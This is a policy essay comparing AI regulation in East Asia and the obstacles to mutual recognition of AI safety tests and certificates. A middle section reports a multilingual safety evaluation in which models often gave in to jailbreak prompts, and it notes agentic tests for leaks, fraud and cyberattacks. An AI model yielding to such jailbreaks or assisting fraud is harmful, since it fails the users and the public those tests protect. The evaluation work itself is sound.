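Article 27 of the Act provides for ethics principles, and the government announced them on 24 August 2026. The official text, *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), presents them as values for everyone who develops or uses AI. The three values are human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity. The seven principles under them are human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. They follow national guidelines from 2020 that had three principles and ten requirements, several of them nearly the same as the new ones.

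Korea's new AI ethics principles are voluntary. In *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026), Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University said that the principles declare what the government considers important and that "there are no sanctions for not following them". He wanted industries to write concrete codes for their own services. An unnamed industry official said that companies have to do these things anyway and that the principles have little practical effect. The government plans to add case studies and checklists for particular sectors.

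The same criticisms could be made of the lists of 2017 to 2019. But the new text covers people whom the Act's notices don't reach. Its transparency principle calls for information about the use of AI and the criteria it applies, particularly when AI affects someone's rights or opportunities. A hospital that followed it would tell the 400 applicants about the ranking. The principle is better than the statute's rule, but it would be more useful as a short binding clause than as one of seven ideals.

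### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act came into force in stages, in June and September 2025. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and including every minister, to draft a national plan. According to PPC Land, a news site on marketing technology, the Act does not require approval before release, define classes of risk, impose fines, or give regulators the power to compel access to a company's systems or data. Companies that develop or use AI must cooperate with government measures, but the Act sets no punishment for refusing.

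The government's main tool is Article 16, under which it gathers information on AI, analyses cases in which improper use has infringed people's rights, and considers how to respond. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information. While preparing the bill, the government also envisaged publishing the names of companies responsible for serious cases, which is the nearest thing to a sanction.

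There were two main reasons for this restraint. First, existing laws already punish many of the harms. A company that leaks patients' data breaks the privacy law whether or not it used AI. Second, the government feared falling behind. In the communications ministry's 2024 white paper, only 9.1% of people surveyed in Japan had used generative AI, against 56.3% in China. The government hoped that a light law would encourage development and that visible official attention would calm the public, much as Susumu Hirano had argued in 2017.

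Japan relies mainly on voluntary guidelines. Two ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business in 2024, with a checklist for every company involved with AI. It covers whether the company takes care not to harm anyone's life, body, property or mind, and whether it gives the people concerned information about its system "to a reasonable and technically possible extent". The checklist can start a useful conversation inside a company that has never thought about bias, but it sets no pass mark, so it can't be used to determine whether a hospital chatbot, for example, is safe.

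Reputation is supposed to push companies to follow guidance that is not legally binding. Japan led the G7's Hiroshima Process, which produced a code of conduct for advanced AI and a reporting system at the OECD. By spring 2026, 25 companies had published reports there, according to PPC Land. Competitors and campaigners can compare the answers, and customers can ask other companies why they have not reported. This gives well-known companies a reason to take part, but a small firm that sells hiring software to other businesses has much less public reputation to lose.

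Two early cases involved requests from the Japanese government to AI companies. In October 2025 it asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright, after users of the video app Sora 2 had made clips of famous anime characters. In January 2026 it asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised pictures of real people. Both companies tightened their rules at around the time of the requests. But American film studios were also pressing OpenAI, and X faced investigations in Europe and the blocking of Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia. The Japanese requests may have helped, but nobody can separate their effect from that of governments and rights holders with stronger means of pressure. A case in which only Japan objected to a harmful product would be a better test.

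### Taiwan and Hong Kong

Taiwan's legislature passed its AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and the president promulgated it the following month. The Act, which has 20 articles according to PPC Land, sets out seven principles, and almost all its instructions are for the government. The state must prevent AI from harming people's lives, freedom or property and from spreading misleading information. The Ministry of Digital Affairs must promote a risk classification that matches international practice, and the regulator of each sector may then write its own rules. Any product that a regulator designates as high-risk must carry a warning.

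Taiwan's government has until early 2028, a two-year period, to review existing laws and change any that conflict with the Act. Until the health authorities act, a company that sells a medical chatbot in Taiwan has much the same legal duties as before. Leaving the rules to each sector's regulator lets health authorities decide how many missed heart attacks are acceptable, which a general AI law would do badly, but a slow regulator leaves its whole sector without AI-specific rules.

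Hong Kong has no AI law and has issued guidelines instead. In June 2024 the privacy commissioner published a model framework for organisations that buy AI. It recommends matching human oversight to the risk, with a person keeping control of decisions in high-risk uses, which are likely to include assessing job applicants. In April 2025 the Digital Policy Office added a generative AI guideline for developers, service providers and users, with four levels of risk.

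The commissioner's framework has some legal force because it is based on the privacy ordinance. If a hospital mishandles applicants' data, the commissioner can order it to stop, and ignoring the order is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. On paper, that is tougher than anything in Korea's AI Basic Act for a comparable failure. But the ordinance protects personal data, so a chatbot that keeps every message confidential but tells a heart attack patient to stay at home would not normally break it.

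### Why China has no single AI law

China has no general AI law, but most of its AI rules are binding. The internet regulator has issued rules for one type of product at a time, from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to AI companions in 2026. It can write such rules in months, see how companies react and adjust the rules. A general law would have to pass through the national legislature, and ministries would have to agree on who is in charge. It would also fix definitions for a technology that keeps changing. The State Council listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and then dropped it.

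The legislature has instead added AI provisions to existing statutes. In October 2025 it revised the Cybersecurity Law for the first time, adding an article under which the state supports AI research, improves ethical rules and strengthens risk monitoring. AI Safety in China interprets the article as a policy signal because it creates no new duties for developers.

This approach has produced overlapping rules. A developer with one chatbot may have to consult separate texts on algorithms, synthetic content, generative services, labels and personal data. In a 2025 *Science* article, leading Chinese legal scholars, with co-authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek, argued for simplifying the rules and perhaps combining them in one law. They approved of the exemptions for research and for releasing open models, but wanted more caution with the most advanced open models and better evidence from developers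 that their safety measures work.

Three groups of scholars have drafted AI laws. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), translated by CSET, is a full-length draft statute covering the development, provision, use and supervision of AI. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' model law includes the licences for high-risk activities mentioned earlier. Scholars at Nanjing University released a third text, the "AI Basic Law 1.0", on 9 April 2026. According to AI Safety in China, it is much shorter than the others and contains only principles, on which regulators would base detailed rules.

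The Nanjing draft looks like the easiest of the three to pass, because it would leave the internet regulator's rules in place. For the same reason, it would do the least for companies that have to consult five texts. Political interest has grown since the draft appeared. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for new laws and systems to monitor risk, according to Trivium China (2026), a consultancy. Either one comprehensive statute or more targeted rules would answer that call.

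### How the arguments held up

The main argument for binding rules is that they let someone outside the company demand an answer and act if none comes. The best evidence in the region comes from South Korea, where DeepSeek changed its practices within three months under a regulator that could issue orders. Japan's disclosure code for training data provides no such powers, and when Google gave its reasons for not answering questions about individual web addresses, no further action followed. This evidence is thin because there is only one case on each side, and DeepSeek's concerned an older privacy law. The AI Basic Act's own sanctions remain untested.

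Accountability also means that an injured person can get compensation, and here the Korean Act does little. South Korea's media regulator is preparing a separate law to protect AI users, and iNews24's *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* (2026) describes an outline that experts presented on 30 November 2026. If an AI agent caused harm by acting without the user's confirmation, the law would presume that the company was negligent. At the same event, the lawyer Kim Ha-na said that a family whose child died after conversations with a chatbot can hardly prove the company's fault today. She wanted companies to keep the conversations, give users access to them and bear the burden of proof. Her proposals would help the hospital's patients more than any of the notices in the AI Basic Act, because the developer has records that the patient lacks.

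Supporters of binding rules also promise legal certainty, but Korea's law has not yet provided it. Ten months after the law took effect, lawyers were still debating who had to do what, and the guidelines that might settle the question bind neither companies nor courts. The first official confirmations and court cases should help, so the uncertainty may be due more to the law being new than to its being binding. Voluntary guidance also leaves companies uncertain, because a Japanese company that ignores the business guidelines breaks no law, but a judge might still treat them as evidence of what a careful company does.

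Opponents of binding rules worry about small firms, because writing a risk plan costs roughly the same whether a company has ten customers or ten thousand. The Korean fine doesn't depend on company size either. Thirty million won is 3% of annual revenue for a start-up with sales of 1 billion won, which gives it reason to worry, but 0.003% for a company with sales of 1 trillion won, which could treat the fine as a fee. The proposed user protection law would tie its fines to revenue, which is fairer to small firms and harder for large ones to ignore. The ministry has also promised to help pay for certificates and impact assessments. Nobody seems to have measured what compliance has cost since January, and the grace period would make any figure from 2026 too low. Voluntary rules also impose costs, as the eleven Japanese AI companies that objected to the disclosure code made clear.

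Statutes can change quickly when politicians care, though guidance ought to have the advantage when technology is changing fast. The Korean Assembly amended its law before it took effect and then received nine more bills in about six weeks. Korea also put its computing threshold in the decree, which the government can change without a vote. China's regulator is quicker still, and its rules bind. The drawback of this speed is that companies have to keep rereading the rules. At the November event, a lawyer for Wrtn, a Korean chatbot company, proposed trying industry rules first and legislating only where they fail. A prosecutor, Shin Hye-jin, replied in effect that there was no time, since ministries could take years to agree and even a law next year would be late.

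Critics of binding rules have the strongest evidence when they argue that governments lack the capacity to administer them. The National Information Society Agency, which runs much of the Korean system for high-impact AI, has assigned eight people to the task, all of whom also have other duties, 최 (2026) reports in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직*. The agency's plan gives a figure of about 30% for this work. If that is each person's share of time, the country has the equivalent of 2.4 full-time staff to advise companies, support impact assessments and prepare inspections in ten areas, including nuclear plants and schools. The agency's head told the Assembly in October that he would consider hiring more.

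The staff would also have trouble finding violations. A company that wrongly decides its hiring tool is not high-impact keeps that decision in its own files and sends nothing to the ministry. Officials would probably learn of the mistake only from a complaint. The 360 rejected applicants have the most reason to complain, but they may never find out that a tool ranked them.

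## Why certificates and standards do not carry across borders

Suppose the hospital chatbot comes from a company in Beijing and has completed the CAC's filing, and a hospital in Seoul wants to buy it. If South Korea accepted the Chinese tests, which is called mutual recognition, nobody would have to pay for new ones. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025) defines mutual recognition as one country accepting that another's rules are good enough, which means giving up some of its freedom to regulate.

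The five places do not seem to have any such agreement on AI safety tests. For one to work, South Korea and China, for example, would have to define safety in roughly the same way and test for it in comparable ways. Each side would have to know how the other tests, trust its assessors and be able to examine the model itself. The agreement would also have to make a result from one country legally valid in the other.

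### One score for two kinds of safety

Reviewers in the Chinese filing test check for 31 risks, all of which fall under *anquan*, a word that means both safety and security. A Korean health official would share the concern about discrimination and serious medical errors but would not care whether a chatbot had criticised the Communist Party.

The official cannot use a single score to separate these concerns. At least 400 of the 2,000 questions in the smallest permitted bank must be about "socialist core values", so a sample of 1,000 might contain 200 of them. If the chatbot gives 920 safe answers, its score on the other 800 questions could be anywhere from 90% (if all 80 unsafe answers were among them) to 100% (if none were). A separate score for each group of risks would remove this uncertainty.

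The other direction has no such easy remedy. Officials in Beijing are unlikely to accept a Japanese test that has no questions on subversion or separatism, and a laboratory in Tokyo would have good reasons not to write any. Better testing methods will not remove this political obstacle, but Beijing could still accept the Japanese results on medical advice and test the political questions itself.

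Chinese and foreign ideas of safety may be moving closer on the most severe risks. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives two visitors' differing impressions of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the regulators still understood safety as security and control of information. Paul Triolo thought this was beginning to change, with more attention to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A test for those dangers would be easier to share, since no government in the region wants a chatbot to help someone attack a hospital's computers.

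### The same questions in ten languages

A good test result in Mandarin may not hold in Korean. The best evidence comes from a joint test by nine members of an international network of AI safety institutes. Singapore led the test, and Japan and South Korea took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked.

The institutes took 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). They translated all or some of these into nine languages, including Japanese, Korean, Mandarin and Cantonese. Singapore's institute tested two open models on the prompts, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both now old. A third model rated whether each answer was acceptable, and human reviewers checked its ratings.

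On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Results in other languages were usually a little worse than in English. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, and in Japanese and Korean at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time.

The automated judge was also less reliable in some languages. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 10.6% in Mandarin and 6.7% in Korean. In one Japanese set of 400 answers, the reviewers found 81 unacceptable, and the judge flagged 41 of those. Under the Chinese pass mark of 90%, the model would have failed by one answer on the judge's ratings (359 of 400) and by 41 on the reviewers' ratings (319 of 400). The judge never rejected an answer in this set that the reviewers accepted, so a laboratory could use it for a first screening and have people read everything it passes.

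Part of the difficulty is cultural. Models tended to avoid blunt refusals in Japanese and Korean, and the judge often failed to recognise polite ones. It missed 85 refusals in the same 400 Japanese answers.

Testing in Cantonese also raised a legal problem. Canada's institute translated the prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer worked as a test because the poem's copyright in Canada had expired in 2016. A country that protects works for 70 years after the author's death might still count the copying as infringement. The models also rarely answered in Cantonese. One replied entirely in English to half the prompts and entirely in Mandarin to another 42%.

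The figures are rough because the institutes ran most tests once and had few reviewers. The Japanese reviewers could see which model had written an answer and how the judge had rated it, which may have influenced them. Korean reviewers often disagreed, and one changed their mind on a second reading. No institute from mainland China, Hong Kong or Taiwan took part, although two of the ten languages were Chinese.

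The hospital in Seoul should repeat any test that depends on language. It might accept a Chinese test result on whether the company encrypts patients' messages, but it would need Korean speakers to write and judge the descriptions of chest pain. This obstacle is mostly technical, and governments could remove much of it by paying for more native speakers and better test questions.

### Methods, assessors and access

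The CAC does not publish the questions its officials ask or the scores, and Korean certifiers publish little more. Some secrecy is sensible. Canada's institute recommends being open about an evaluation's purpose and method but withholding details that help people build weapons or get past safeguards, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

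Laboratories could share such details in confidence. A Korean laboratory could receive the Chinese questions, rerun a random 100 of them and compare its score with the published one. If the published score was 92%, chance could easily explain a gap of five points but not one of 20.

The two laboratories would also have to run the model in the same way. A model can give different answers if a tester changes its settings or the wording of the instructions. The international network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, completed its first guide to good practice when it met in Seoul in July 2026. The guide covers the choice of benchmarks, the settings, the scoring and the records a tester should keep. The network wrote it for independent evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026), and Chinese laboratories can use it even though China is not a member.

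Assessors are still scarce, and Japan has accredited only two certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. Even so, certificates for this standard are the most easily recognized abroad, because auditors everywhere work from the same text and accreditation bodies in different countries review each other. However, they cover only how a company manages AI.

Testing bodies find it harder to earn trust abroad than to build technical skill. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has some of China's best testers, but it also develops models and has government support. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the lab can demand access to a competitor's unreleased model. A Korean official might therefore doubt its independence and authority. A Chinese official could similarly object to the several roles of Korea's TTA.

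A laboratory in Seoul can download an open Chinese model and test it without permission. But the hospital is buying a finished chatbot with its own instructions, filters and medical sources, and the laboratory can examine those only if the company cooperates. If the company changes them after the test, the laboratory may never know. China introduced new export controls on AI in 2026, although Concordia AI does not expect them to end the release of open models.

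### Three institutes with different jobs

State-backed AI safety institutes are the obvious bodies to check each other's tests. Japan set up its institute in February 2024 and South Korea in November 2024. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

| | Japan | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | An institute within a government IT agency | An institute within a state research body | A coalition of universities, laboratories and research centres |
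| Main work | Evaluation methods, guides and standards | Research, evaluation and policy support | Representing China abroad and advising the government |
| Testing | Reran the Japanese part of the language test | Ran variations of a later test of agents | No tests of its own as of June 2025, but several members test models |
| International network | Member | Member | Not a member |

None of the three can ban a product. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff or budget, and suggested that the coalition spared the government from choosing a winner among rival institutions. That makes sense within China, but a laboratory in Seoul that wanted to question a test result would have to work out which member institution to contact.

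The countries' testing methods are more alike than their institutions. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the Shanghai AI Laboratory used the British institute's testing software to study severe risks similar to those that American and British testers look for. Singapore has worked with another CnAISDA member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on adversarial testing. American institutions would find this harder because the United States put the Beijing academy on a trade blacklist in March 2025.

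Membership of the network does not amount to mutual recognition either. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the later test, in which members examined whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks. The part on leaks and fraud had about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's verdicts on the English answers, and South Korea also tried different models, settings and instructions for the judge.

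*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines who did what in the network's three published exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools to analyse the answers. Other members contributed questions, translations and reviews, and only some ran tests themselves. The paper argues that an evaluator is independent only if it can choose what to test, run and repeat the test, and publish the result without anyone else's approval. By that measure, even a close partner of Singapore may be taking some of Singapore's results on trust. The documents do not show whether members wanted a larger role, and dividing the work is cheaper.

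The network dropped "safety" from its name in late 2025, after the United Kingdom pressed for a change, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (2025), the head of South Korea's institute told Yoo that the group needed to realign its priorities because AI was advancing so fast. The new name suits a group that compares methods. It also leaves out the question of what level of risk is acceptable, which countries would have to settle in any agreement on certificates.

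### What a legal agreement would exchange

Mutual recognition matters most where a test is compulsory. Mainland China requires one before a company offers a chatbot to the public. Japan and South Korea do not, so a Chinese company can already sell its chatbot in South Korea without a Korean safety certificate. A mutual recognition treaty would therefore let Japanese and South Korean developers avoid the CAC's test, but would give Chinese developers much less. The Chinese government would have little reason to sign unless it got something else in return.

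The balance would change if South Korea or Japan made certificates more valuable. South Korea already tells users of high-impact AI to give priority to certified systems. If it extended that priority to products with a recognised Chinese certificate, the Beijing company would gain customers. Korean certifiers would lose some and would probably object.

Car regulation shows that technical agreement is possible. Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, members accept each other's approvals of vehicle systems where they apply the same regulation. Japan and South Korea belong to it. China belongs only to a later agreement, from 1998, which produces common technical rules but does not require members to accept foreign approvals. All three countries can therefore write similar rules for brakes or automated steering, but only Japan and South Korea have committed to accepting each other's approvals.

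### The United Nations University study

Chin and colleagues wrote the most direct study of how to connect such rules, for the United Nations University's institute in Macau. It covers self-driving vehicles, education and cross-border data in mainland China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Researchers from each country compared objectives, ethical principles, binding rules, technical standards and other features to find tools that most of the four already used and tools that reinforced each other.

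The four governments agree most in the language they use for ethics and in their vehicle standards. All four endorse safety, transparency and accountability, but they have no common definition of words such as "privacy" and "security". They agree more closely on vehicles. China's safety standard for electronic systems is equivalent to an ISO standard, and South Korea has adapted its rules to a UN regulation on automated lane keeping.

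Liability rules still differ, so the same certificate could have different consequences in court. China presumes that the operator of a self-driving vehicle is responsible for a crash. South Korea also holds the operator responsible first, but allows claims against the manufacturer or software supplier if a defect contributed. The study also lists 12 international bodies with overlapping work on AI standards and warns that small companies will struggle to follow them all.

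The study's 20 recommendations include a global safety benchmark, a single national body in each country to deal with foreign partners, and mutual recognition of audits, data protection certificates and test results. South Korea is already exploring mutual recognition of AI audits and certificates, though the study does not name its partners. The study gives timelines for 14 recommendations but marks all 14 as high priority, which does not help a government with money for only two or three decide which to fund. The benchmark was due by the end of 2026 and does not seem to exist yet.

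SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, paid for the study, and CAICT led the Chinese part. This may explain why the entry on China describes the country's data export rules as in line with "data free flow with trust", although those rules require state approval for many transfers. The researchers mostly compared documents and did not follow a product from one country to another to see where officials rejected its certificate. That would be a good next study.

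### Rivals who borrow from each other

East Asian governments read each other's rules closely. Taiwan's 2019 research guidelines cited Japan's social principles, and an early Taiwanese proposal for a basic law drew on both Chinese and Japanese models. Japan's economy ministry considered Singapore's practice in 2021 when it concluded that general binding rules for AI were unnecessary. CAICT's 2022 white paper on AI referred to Japan.

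China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan borrow ideas partly because they compete. All four depend on exports and sell into the same technology supply chains, so each wants to know what rules its companies will face. A government can borrow an idea and keep control of how it is applied, but it gives up some control when it accepts a foreign certificate. Each government also has agencies, laws and relations with industry that fit its existing approach, which makes change difficult.

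Governments also try to get their own rules adopted abroad. A company whose home standard becomes the international one has already done most of the work of complying. Japan took its 2017 draft guidelines to the G7 and the OECD, and the OECD's 2019 principles were fairly similar. Chinese experts who lead work in ISO/IEC committees have a similar opportunity to promote China's rules.

### Where negotiations could start

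ISO/IEC committees are the most practical place to agree on terms and methods, because experts from China, Japan and South Korea already take part in them. The committees could write a standard requiring test reports to state the language tested, the model's version, the settings and a score for each kind of risk. South Korea would not have to accept a pass from a Chinese test, but its officials could understand the result. Taiwan belongs to neither ISO nor the IEC, so it would have to copy the standard without having had a vote on it.

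All five places belong to APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, which has held workshops on AI, but its decisions are not binding. Its business council noted in 2020 that members had not reached a consensus on the main issues. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Singapore, Chile and New Zealand created in 2020, goes a little further by including a promise to promote trustworthy AI. China and South Korea applied to join. The standards bodies of China, Japan and South Korea have met regularly since the early 2000s, but their talks do not seem to have produced an agreement to accept each other's AI tests.

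China's own proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Graylin and colleagues name ten of them, including Russia, Indonesia and Brazil, but not Japan or South Korea. The organisation's first plans are mostly about training and access to AI for developing countries. Japan and South Korea could ask to observe any work on testing without joining the organisation, although their governments may worry that this would lend support to Chinese standards.

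A more modest idea from a session at the Shanghai conference was for governments to keep their own laws but agree on "interfaces", such as a shared list of incident types and a common reporting form. The model was the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for avoiding collisions at sea, although neither trusted the other. This approach might suit South Korea and China, since a report that a chatbot had sent heart attack patients home would be useful to both governments, whatever they thought of each other's politics.

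The dialogue between China and the United States could make it easier or harder for certificates and standards to carry across borders. Concordia AI reported the dialogue's launch in May 2026. After a summit in September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Donald Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping in November that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). If the two powers agree on how to describe an incident, Japan and South Korea will probably adopt the same terms. If the talks fail, Japan and South Korea may find it harder to cooperate openly with Chinese laboratories, because the United States is their main ally.

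### How much should be common

The simplest argument for common rules is that they would make testing cheaper. If a full safety test cost $20,000 (an invented figure), a developer selling in all five places would pay $100,000 for five separate tests. If 60% of each test were the same everywhere and one laboratory did that part once, the total would fall to $52,000 ($12,000 for the shared part and $8,000 for the rest in each place). The saving would matter most to small developers, who might otherwise leave out the smaller markets. Common rules would also let a hospital compare a Korean chatbot with a Japanese one.

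Local rules also have advantages. Copyright law, medical services and polite ways of refusing differ between countries, so a single test would be wrong somewhere. Governments can also learn from each other's experiments, such as whether China's tests before release prevent harm and whether Japan's disclosure code gets companies to describe their training data. If every country adopted the same flawed test, none would have a better one to compare it with. Chin and colleagues accept that some competition between regulators is productive and recommend a middle course between one law for everyone and complete fragmentation.

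The case for common rules is strongest for dangers that differ little from place to place, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It is weakest for political content, because either South Korea and Japan would have to accept Chinese censorship or China would have to give it up. Medical advice falls in between. Doctors in the three countries could agree on which symptoms need an ambulance and how to count a missed emergency. Local doctors and patients would then write the symptom descriptions in their own language, and each health ministry would decide how many missed emergencies to allow.
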